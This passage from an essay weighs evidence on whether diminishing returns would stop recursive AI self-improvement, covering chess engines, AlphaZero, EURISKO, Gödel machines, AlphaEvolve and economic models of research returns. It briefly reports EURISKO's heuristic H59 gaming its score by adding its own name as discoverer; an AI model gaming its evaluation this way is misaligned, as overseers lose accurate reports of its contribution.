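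We can't just add these gains to 3547, because the size of a gain depends on the openings. From the normal starting position, the best programs would draw almost every game against each other, so organisers of computer tournaments start games from positions in which one side already has an advantage. In the 2026 final reported in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*, such openings led to 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses for Stockfish. Felten's forecast may be roughly correct for ordinary chess, even though the programs are still getting better at positions that leave more room for error.

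If chess ratings do flatten, it will be because the game has a ceiling. That would be little evidence about diminishing returns and no evidence about how much AI design can improve. Felten's better evidence is the long straight section of the chart, where programs were far from perfect and each equal gain in rating still required multiplying the computing power by the same factor.

### AlphaZero's training loop

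Stockfish's developers improved their program by testing changes. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Its training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. The program searches ahead, concentrating on the moves that the network favours. This usually produces a better choice of move than the network's first guess.
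3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to what the search chose and its estimates come closer to how the games ended. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

The search improves on the network's judgement, and training the network on the results gives the next search a better starting point. As with expert iteration in theorem proving, the program never changes its own learning method.

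AlphaZero's rating rose steeply at the start of training and then levelled off. A curve of this shape doesn't necessarily mean the program has reached a limit. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, used AlphaZero's algorithm to train networks of many sizes on two smaller games, Connect Four and Pentago. In both, the best rating for a given amount of computing rose by about 220 points with each tenfold increase in computing. A program that improved at this rate, training on the same computers throughout, would gain 220 points between the first hour and the tenth, and another 220 by the hundredth. On a graph of rating against hours, this would look very much like a plateau.

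Some plateaus reflect real limits. A network of a given size eventually stops improving, while a larger one can reach a higher level. Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero used much smaller networks than the trend in the smaller games implies is best for that much computing. If that trend also holds for chess and Go, DeepMind could have built stronger players with bigger networks. The other limit is perfect play. A conventional program can play Connect Four perfectly, and the networks' ratings in that game stayed on the straight line until they were within about 10 points of the program's.

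The 220 points per tenfold increase are close to the 242 and 246 that Thompson and colleagues found for chess and Go, although those programs worked in quite different ways. This similarity supports the skeptics because it suggests that learning from self-play does not escape diminishing returns. But the figure varies between games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes earlier work by Jones on the board game Hex, in which ratings also rose with the logarithm of computing, at the same rate on boards of different sizes. Neumann and Gros calculate from Jones's data that playing strength in Hex grew roughly as computing to the power of 1.3, so ten times the computing multiplied a program's strength by about twenty. If returns are measured by playing strength, they diminish in Connect Four but increase in Hex.

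### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo, which had studied a large collection of human games, beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015. The following year it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. AlphaGo Zero then started without any human games and in three days taught itself to play far better than any person.

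In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo Zero came less than two years after AlphaGo and had a much simpler design. AlphaGo Zero was nothing like a "seed AI", his term for an AI that begins a process of recursive self-improvement. He concludes that self-improvement is only one of several things that affect how quickly a system's ability can grow.

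This is a strong argument against expecting machines to pass human ability slowly because earlier programs improved slowly. It is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go did not help anyone design its successor, so the jump shows that ability can rise very quickly without a feedback loop between generations, but not what such a loop would do. The jump also required a lot of computing. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

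Skeptics can also point to how well Go suits self-play. One of Felten's readers explained that the game involves no chance, both players see everything, the set of moves is definite and it is obvious who has won. These features let a program play millions of games and learn the true result of each, but few real problems have them.

Yudkowsky doubts that the distinction is sharp. He notes that humanity also taught itself, since we had no aliens to learn from. But this took us thousands of years, partly because we had to try our ideas out in the physical world and wait for the results. Even if general ability can be learned by something like self-play, humanity's example doesn't show that it can be learned in three days.

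In chess the new method made less difference at first. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, though one of Felten's readers complained that DeepMind had disabled Stockfish's tables of openings and endgames and had forced it to spend exactly a minute on each move. Two years later Stockfish 11 still had no neural network, but according to its release notes it was 150 points stronger than the version that lost. Stockfish 12 added a small network in 2020 and gained 174 points over version 11 in one of the developers' tournaments, whereas version 11 had gained 32 over version 10. So even in chess, the best-known example of straight-line progress, one change of method added as much strength as several years of ordinary improvement.

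### Weather, proteins and oil

Progress is harder to interpret in practical uses of computing than in games, because it can slow for reasons unrelated to the technology. Money is often one of them, even in chess. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware behind chess programs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, then fell because people wanted cheaper systems. Spending on Go peaked in 2008, when one team borrowed supercomputers, and again when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

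The US government's three-day temperature forecasts were wrong by 5.8 °F on average in 1972 and by 3.0 °F in 2017. This improvement took roughly 250 million times more computing, or a tenfold increase for each third of a degree. But the underlying problem does not become exponentially harder in the sense of premise 1. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much computing, so the computing required grows only as the cube of the resolution. The returns are poor mainly because a finer grid improves the forecast so little. Small errors in the initial measurements also grow over time, so forecasters run the same model many times with slightly different starting points, which can multiply the computing by 50 to 100.

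A small improvement can still be worth a lot of money. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy. They worry that once chips stop getting cheaper, the cost of each improvement will rise as fast as the computing it requires. That would limit what people are willing to pay for, but a forecaster with a large enough budget could still make the improvements. Their data also end in 2017, before forecasters began to use neural networks that learn from past weather and can produce a forecast with far less computing.

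The evidence on predicting the shapes into which proteins fold is much thinner. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from a regular competition and could work out how much computing only five systems used. Two of these were DeepMind's AlphaFold and its successor, AlphaFold 2, and the figure for the first AlphaFold had to be estimated from another system. With so few data points, nobody can tell how much of AlphaFold 2's success came from extra computing and how much from its new design. I would not use this evidence to support either side.

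Oil exploration is the most clearly commercial of these cases, and it shows that outcomes can be misleading. Oil companies use supercomputers to model how seismic waves travel through rock, then drill where the model suggests there is oil. At BP, ten times the computing power was associated with a success rate 43 percentage points higher in exploratory offshore wells. But the oil that was easy to find was running out, and with fixed computing power the success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which by the same estimate would have added only about 10 points a year. A company in this position could see its success rate fall every year while its models improved.

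These numbers come only from BP, so they could be well off. Thompson and colleagues had meant to include three other companies, but they had too little data for ExxonMobil and Total and did not trust Chevron's figures, which often jumped between 0% and 100% from one year to the next. Still, the same problem arises for any product whose users move on to harder cases as the easy ones run out. For such products, a falling or flat success rate is poor evidence that the technology has stopped improving.

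## Programs built to improve themselves

AlphaZero became far better at chess, but it never changed how it learned. Nor did nearly any other system in the historical record, so their slowing gains are only indirect evidence about self-improvement. A few researchers have built programs designed to improve their own methods. If the objection is right, its effects should be clearest in these programs.

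### AM

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called AM that looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. It made conjectures but couldn't prove them. It relied on heuristics, which were rules that recommended an action in a certain kind of situation. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1981) gives the example of a rule that, when an operation takes two things of the same kind, recommends seeing what happens if both are the same thing. This rule leads from addition to doubling and from multiplication to squaring. Another heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases, such as numbers with extremely few divisors, which include the primes.

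AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and worked on the one with the best reasons in its favour. The relevant heuristics then filled in facts, defined new concepts and added more tasks to the list. In one hour of computing, AM got from sets to whole numbers, arithmetic and primes, and came up with Goldbach's conjecture.

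AM's rate of discovery then fell sharply. Lenat judged 125 of the first 200 concepts that AM defined to be acceptable, but only 29 of the next 300. A concept was acceptable if mathematicians already had a name for it and AM had made some non-trivial conjecture about it. AM's poor concepts in number theory included numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat blamed a shortage of suitable heuristics, because AM was exploring number theory with rules about sets. To test this, he added one rule by hand, that conjectures about a concept are more promising if they involve the operations in its definition. The definition of a prime involves division, so the rule favours conjectures about multiplying or dividing primes over conjectures about adding them. When Lenat restarted AM, it found 27 of the 29 useful concepts and only 220 poor ones instead of 271. The success rate rose from just under 10% to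 11%, and he estimated that AM would need a few tens of new rules to get back to 62.5%. Such rules also have drawbacks. This one would have steered AM away from its most famous find, Goldbach's conjecture, which is about adding primes.

### EURISKO

Lenat built his next program, EURISKO, to discover the missing heuristics itself. AM had repeatedly gathered examples, looked for patterns, formed hypotheses and defined new concepts. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) added two steps to this cycle. EURISKO would occasionally turn its experience into new heuristics and, more rarely, change the format in which it stored its knowledge.

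EURISKO stored heuristics in the same way as any other concept, so a heuristic could examine and alter other heuristics, or even itself. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, also from 1983, describes one such attempt:

1. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic recommended generalising whatever often succeeds.
2. H12 had a preliminary test of the form "A and B". EURISKO changed the "and" to "or", which made a new heuristic that seemed relevant much more often.
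3. EURISKO tried the new heuristic and found that it was really relevant no more often than H12.
4. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.
5. EURISKO followed these rules only some of the time, recorded how well they worked, and permanently kept the first one and a variant of the second.

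This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because the surviving rules affected how EURISKO modified heuristics from then on. EURISKO's freedom to modify itself also caused problems. One heuristic, H59, earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to stop EURISKO from modifying some of the code. EURISKO could also rewrite the code that controlled what it did next, but it introduced bugs every time it tried.

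EURISKO's greatest success came in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A player has to weigh about fifty factors to design a single ship, according to Johnson (1984) in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Most entrants in the 1981 US championship brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns, but EURISKO had used trial and error in simulated battles to design a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missile weapons. It won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982.

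Many of EURISKO's best ideas relied on loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, which left enough crew after the first hit.

EURISKO's second win shows that what it learned in one round sped up the next. In 1981 it had concluded that the right choice in designing a fleet is usually near, but not at, an extreme. In 1982 it used this heuristic to quickly design an almost defenceless ship that had a key role in the new fleet.

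But Lenat regularly intervened in EURISKO's search. The trial and error for Traveller took about 1,300 hours of computing, and after every 12 hours or so, roughly a hundred times in all, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. EURISKO produced all the unusual designs, while Lenat caught mistakes that would have wasted enormous amounts of time.

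EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Testing a new heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because EURISKO might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic was any good. This supports Walsh's suspicion that learning how to learn is harder than learning a task.

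### Why EURISKO ran out of steam

By 1983 Lenat had a different explanation for AM's decline. AM defined its concepts in short pieces of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a definition often produced another sensible concept. This stopped working as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, partly because the number of possible definitions grows exponentially with length. With 100 choices for each word, there are 10^40 possible twenty-word definitions.

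Early versions of EURISKO had the same problem with heuristics, some of which had conditions more than a page long. Changing them almost always produced something useless. Over several years Lenat broke the heuristics up into small standard parts, and as the average part shrank from 60 lines of code to 3, the changes began to succeed again. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) emphasised how much discovery depends on how a program represents its knowledge. EURISKO's returns therefore rose for a while, mostly because Lenat had redesigned it.

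In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) described a more specific fault, which he found after partly rebuilding both programs at MIT. The heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers converted every list of a given length into the same standard list. The heuristic could recognise only a few simple ways of altering lists, and the standard lists had no structure left for it to work on, so it never succeeded again. Haase argued that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use each one as material for the next. A better-designed program might avoid this fault, whereas a general law of diminishing returns would apply to any design.

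The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM* that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Lenat had given success rates for AM's earlier and later concepts, but his 1983 papers don't give them for EURISKO. He does mention in those papers that EURISKO ran out of things to try in Traveller.

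In *recursion magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He thought it stalled because each improvement led to too few further ones. He illustrated this with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to find proportionally more optimisations. The next version is 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total gain never exceeds 25%.

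Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO's self-improvement loop was weak because the program changed itself blindly or by simple rules, without the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. He didn't find this surprising in a program so far below human intelligence. A commenter replied that all insights eventually "bottom out" as EURISKO did, and some AI researchers call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy" because so many learning programs have stalled. This objection fits the record up to then, but it is weaker as a prediction about programs that start with far more ability, because none of the stalled programs had it.

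The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own conclusion that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat then spent decades on Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and concluded that if knowledge matters more than design, a program has less to gain from redesigning itself, so a sudden explosion by that route is less likely.

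Lenat and Hanson were right that knowledge was a bottleneck, but language models, not Cyc, overcame it by training on enormous amounts of text. They can also usually change a program without breaking it, which EURISKO could do only when Lenat had cut the code into small enough pieces.

### The Gödel machine

EURISKO could never be sure that a change to itself was an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that would be. It runs two programs at once: a solver that works on the machine's tasks, and a searcher that looks for better versions of both programs. It improves itself as follows:

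1. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what its designers know about its environment. They also define its utility, a measure of success that takes the cost of computing into account.
2. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code, together with attempted proofs.
3. For each rewrite, it tries to prove that making the change now would bring more expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
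4. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace the solver, the searcher or both. The new code then takes over.

Step 3 is demanding because the proof must also show that rewriting the code now is better than continuing to search, which may find a better rewrite later. This requirement is why Schmidhuber can prove that each rewrite is the best one available, given the machine's axioms and resources.

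Premise 4 is true of a Gödel machine by design, because the machine can improve itself only by proving theorems, so the combinatorial explosion affects it directly. Schmidhuber notes that searching through all proofs in order of size takes time exponential in the size of the proof. His own searcher tries programs that write proofs, since a short program can sometimes write a very long proof. He proves this method is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. Roughly speaking, each additional bit in a program halves its share of the search time. If the shortest suitable program is 50 bits long, about the length of six typed characters, and would take one second to run by itself, the search takes about 36 million years. A better searcher could be faster, but the machine has to find its first proof with the searcher it starts with.

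The theorem provers of 2026 would make the search much easier, but the machine also needs axioms to reason from. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably prove that one sorting program is faster than another. But nobody knows how to write axioms that would let it prove that a change to a neural network's training will make the network a better researcher.

The machine also has trouble verifying new proof searchers. Before it installs one, it needs some assurance that whatever the new searcher proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove this in general even about itself. The machine would also remain subject to the ordinary limits of computation however often it rewrote its code. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the program and its proof searcher as parts of a single computation,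 and those limits apply to the whole.

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and remarks that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people constantly adopt improvements without proof, by trying them out. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described his work on implementing the machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no implementation was feasible until language models could act as agents. The systems that followed dropped the proof requirement, so there is no full Gödel machine whose gains could be measured.

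### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) replaced proof with testing. The program begins with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the experiment, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lasted 80 rounds. In each round, the program picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies records of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code. The program tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and uses larger sets of 50 and 200 for more promising agents. The archive also keeps agents with mediocre scores, because their descendants may do better.

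On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents making the changes stayed the same, and it did worse. So the agents' improvements helped them make further improvements. Nobody had to review their ideas every morning, as Lenat had done with his program.

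However, the language model and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive never changed. A fixed model must have some maximum score, even with perfect tools. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench averages less than 0.4 points per round, but an average doesn't show whether the gains were speeding up or slowing down. Percentage scores are also a poor measure of acceleration, because they must flatten as they approach 100.

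Later programs changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by its clade, which is the agent and its descendants. Its designers had found that an agent's own coding score did not reliably predict how good its descendants would be. This is Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving at it, and it is a problem for anyone on either side who wants to predict self-improvement from test scores. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* mentions a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of the clade measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, a program has to estimate that value by building descendants and testing them.

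In August 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine* identified another weakness in earlier agents, which based each change to themselves on a single attempt at a single task, usually one they had recently failed. The new program compares results across many tasks and lines of descent, and it found improvements to how the agents work that helped with more than one task. Hyperagents, another system from 2026, comes closer to full self-reference by letting agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that it made gains in several domains.

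These successors are evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine had not reached the limits of the approach. But people came up with the ideas of using clades and comparing lines of descent, just as Lenat came up with the idea of breaking up EURISKO's heuristics. A trend across the series would therefore reflect human research as well as self-improvement.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, runs on Google's Gemini models and has helped train models of the same kind. The Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. People choose the program and write the test.

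AlphaEvolve improved the code for multiplying matrices, an operation that makes up much of the computation in training Gemini. Google DeepMind reported that the new code was 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A model thus helped speed up the training of its successors, which did not happen in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

One per cent is a small return for a feedback loop. If every round cut the remaining training time by another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve it. Later savings from the same piece of code would probably be smaller, because no program can multiply matrices faster than the chip allows. But Google DeepMind also said that AlphaEvolve cut this kind of optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. Engineers could spend the saved time on other parts of the system, where there may be more to gain. The 1% figure measures a single improvement.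 To find out whether the savings are growing or shrinking, researchers would need a series of improvements and a record of the effort behind each.

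## When diminishing returns stop a feedback loop and when they do not

Premise 3 is that diminishing returns make self-improvement too weak for runaway growth. This claim is largely mathematical, and several skeptics have published models simple enough to check by hand. The feedback loop stalls in some of these models. But under slightly different assumptions, it never stops, or it improves a system a millionfold even though returns diminish throughout.

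### Gains that shrink from one round to the next

In Walsh's illustration, every gain is half the previous one. A system that starts at level 1 and first gains 0.5 therefore never reaches level 2.

The limit of 2 comes from the numbers in Walsh's example. If the first gain is g and each later gain is a fraction q of the one before, the gains add up to g/(1 − q). In the example, g = 0.5 and q = 0.5, so the total gain is 1. If q were 0.99, returns would still diminish, but the same first gain would lead to a total gain of 50, and the system would end up at 51 times its starting level.

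Shrinking gains can also add up without limit. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to Walsh with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose sum eventually passes any finite number. This example refutes the claim that shrinking gains must run into a ceiling. The series is a poor model of an explosion, though, because its sum takes about 12,000 rounds to pass 10 and about 270 million to pass 20. If each round lasted a day, reaching 20 would take almost 750,000 years.

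So we also need to know how long the rounds take. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord proved that a loop passes every level before some fixed date if and only if the gains add up to infinity and the durations of the rounds add up to a finite total. Walsh's system would stay below 2 even if its rounds took no time. Yampolskiy's series would pass every level within two years if the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before.

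Ord calls this "singular growth" and credits an early example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Such a model must fail at some point, and its usefulness depends on how far the system gets before then.

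### Naam's quadratic difficulty and Felten's logarithm

Naam supposed that the work needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That can't be right. The team had half the AI's intelligence and still managed to build something as intelligent as the AI. The figure of 70% is 1 divided by the square root of 2, and Naam should have multiplied by the square root instead:

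1. A team at level 1 builds a machine at level 2. By the quadratic rule, this takes 2² = 4 units of work.
2. The machine is twice as able as the team, so it does 8 units of work in the same time.
3. With 8 units of work it can build a machine at level √8, or about 2.83.

The successor is therefore 41% more intelligent than its designer, not 30% less. If each generation gets the same amount of time, the next machines are at levels 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and the series approaches 4. Naam was right that this loop levels off, but the limit is four times the level of the original team.

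The limit of 4 also depends on the machine designing each generation from scratch. If it can build on earlier work, it only has to do the additional work needed for a slightly better design. Under the quadratic rule, that additional work rises in proportion to the machine's level, and so does the machine's working speed. The two effects cancel out, so intelligence rises without limit, but at a constant rate rather than explosively.

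Gwern objects that Naam holds computing power fixed. To let it grow in the model, suppose each generation gets twice as many computers as the last, and that doubling the computers is as good as doubling the designer's ability. The machine at level 2 then does 16 units of work, enough to design a machine at level 4. That machine does 64 units, enough to design one at level 8. Intelligence now doubles every generation under Naam's own rule, even if each design starts from scratch. But this growth depends on someone continuing to supply more computers, not on the software alone.

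In a later post, Naam published a reader's graph of several difficulty rules and concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. But the limit on intelligence varies widely with the rule. When each generation starts from nothing, the limit is 8 if difficulty rises with the power 1.5 of intelligence, and 2,048 if it rises with the power 1.1. A skeptic who argues that the loop will stop near human level must therefore assume that difficulty rises steeply.

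Felten used a different equation, dI/dt = log I, where I is intelligence and t is time. A more intelligent machine still improves faster under this rule, but a machine at level 1,000 improves only three times as fast as one at level 10. Intelligence grows roughly like t log t, slightly faster than a straight line. Going from 10 to 1,000 takes about 170 units of time, and the next hundredfold increase takes about 9,500. If AI research obeyed this equation, there would be no explosion. But the logarithm is an assumption too, so the equation illustrates Felten's doubt about Good's argument without adding evidence for it.

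### The Jones equation

Economists have a more flexible equation for how research turns into progress, and they have tried to measure its terms. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of a piece of software, and E is the research effort going into it. The left side is the growth rate of A in percentage terms, and θ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the technology improves. When A doubles, the growth rate from the same effort falls by a factor of 2^β. The exponent λ measures the benefit of more researchers working at once. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the growth rate, because some of them duplicate one another's work.

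When people do the research, E depends on how many of them somebody hires. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers what would happen if AI systems did all of it on a fixed stock of computers, c. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so E = cA. Substituting this into the equation gives

(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

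If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r, so the threshold is r = 1. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

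Naam's quadratic rule fits this equation when work accumulates. It has λ = 1 and β = 2, so r is 0.5.

The equation also shows that premise 3 is ambiguous. Suppose that λ = 1 and r = 2. As total research rises from 1 to 1.41, 2 and 2.83, efficiency rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Each doubling requires 41% more research than the one before, so returns diminish if we count doublings, although they increase if we count absolute units of efficiency. The loop keeps accelerating either way, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, so the next doubling takes about 30% less time. Elo ratings measure something closer to doublings than to absolute units, as the conversion used for Stockfish showed, so we can't tell from a chart of steady or even slowing Elo gains which side of the threshold a field is on.

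### Measured returns to research

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. Their best data are for Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its progress and a daily count of the tests that developers ran. They found r = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, which is below the threshold, but not significantly.

For four other fields, they knew only the average growth in efficiency over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. With so little data, they started from a very wide range of possible values and calculated how much a single observation should narrow it.

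| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers, which are close relatives of theorem provers, have the highest estimated returns of all. This counts against citing provers as proof that returns are too low for an explosion. The estimate is high because SAT solvers improved with few additional researchers. Computer vision improved more than twice as fast, but the figures imply that its number of authors nearly doubled every year, compared with growth of about 9% a year for SAT solvers.

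The SAT estimate is also among the least secure. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time instead of measuring it. They relied on the time leap experiment's conclusion that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, and on the usual rule that hardware performance doubles every two years. The count of authors could also be misleading, because solvers may have benefited from faster test machines and from ideas developed in other fields.

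Epoch AI's summary of the research describes none of the results as statistically significant, although the paper's interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because the interval depends on the Jones equation being correct, which nobody can test with one observation. Before using any data, Erdil and colleagues gave r a 90% probability of being between about 0.03 and 37.5, so even one rough number could narrow the range greatly.

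The Stockfish data give some idea of how far off such estimates might be. Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency by the growth rate of its testing gives r = 2.4, about three times the careful estimate. The median estimates for the other four fields are fairly close to what the same division gives. If they are too high by a similar factor, SAT solvers would still be slightly above the threshold, at about 1.2, and the other three fields would be well below it.

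The threshold also applies only if greater efficiency lets you run more AI researchers. This condition fits the chess and formula-solving figures, which measure how long a program takes to do its task. But the computer vision figure measures how much compute it takes to train a network, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a program needs. Neither is quite the same as the compute needed to run a trained system.

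Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish and regards it as weak evidence against a runaway loop. That seems right to me on whether a loop would reach the threshold for running away, but it leaves open how fast a loop just below that threshold would be.

### A loop just below the threshold

Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476 for Stockfish. They do not calculate what a feedback loop with these returns would do, but putting their estimates into the equation for fully automated research makes the growth rate proportional to A^(−0.084). A then grows roughly like t^12, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^0.084 times as long as the one before, or about 6% longer.

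If the first doubling takes a month, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in about 13 months and a million times more efficient in just over three years. With no slowdown, these gains would take 10 and 20 months. So even when returns are below the threshold, the delay to a millionfold improvement can be less than a year and a half.

This loop is not an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, because its percentage growth rate slows throughout. Each doubling takes longer than the last, as a skeptic might predict, but growth does not level off into a gentle plateau.

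The calculation assumes that AI systems do all the research, that they never run short of computing power and that software stays far from any limit. It also assumes that the first doubling is quick. If it took a year, the millionfold improvement would take about 37 years. Growth also depends on the difference between λ and β, not just on r. With the same r of 0.825 but λ = 1, that difference would be larger, and efficiency would grow only like t^4.7.

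### Thorstad's case from falling research productivity

Thorstad argues that research is like fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the US. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

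Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape diminishing returns. They might avoid some human problems, such as the difficulty of mastering a growing body of knowledge, but he argues that easy discoveries are scarce because of the problem itself, whoever is working on it. Even a small decline in research productivity could compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

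This is a good reason to expect β to be above zero for AI research, but it isn't enough to show that r is below 1. In Thorstad's own example from computing, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold. The industry therefore needed about eighteen times as much research by the end to keep up the pace. That is a little over four doublings of effort for about 21 doublings of transistors, which puts r at around 5. The same simple division gave a result three times too high for Stockfish, but a third of 5 is still well above 1. Chip research, the best-known case of ideas becoming harder to find, may therefore have had returns high enough for a runaway loop, if more transistors had meant proportionally more chip researchers.

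Thorstad could fairly object to this calculation, because progress in chips also required factories that cost billions of dollars, and no number of researchers could have replaced them. Erdil and colleagues also cite criticism that results for chips depend heavily on what counts as research.

Skeptics have better evidence from the economy as a whole. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, the economists behind the eighteen-fold figure, put r at about 0.32 for US productivity. If AI research came to resemble ordinary research, a loop based on it would slow down quickly. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25 from the same data, but they found only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all. The two had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data provided only about three years' worth of information for separating the effects of λ and β.

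Thorstad also argues that a period of rapid growth does not show that the growth will continue. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past data with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Population did grow very fast for a while, but then growth slowed. Thorstad makes the same objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in the machines people design, and gave Alan Turing and an average human as an example. Turing worked at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so his success is weak evidence about the returns after many generations of improvement.

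I think this is a strong reply to predictions of unlimited growth. It is weaker against a prediction of, say, a thousandfold improvement, because population growth also continued for a long time before it slowed. It also applies to pessimistic extrapolations, since a plateau in the theorem provers of 2003 is no better a guide to later progress than Turing's early success.

### Experiments need computing power

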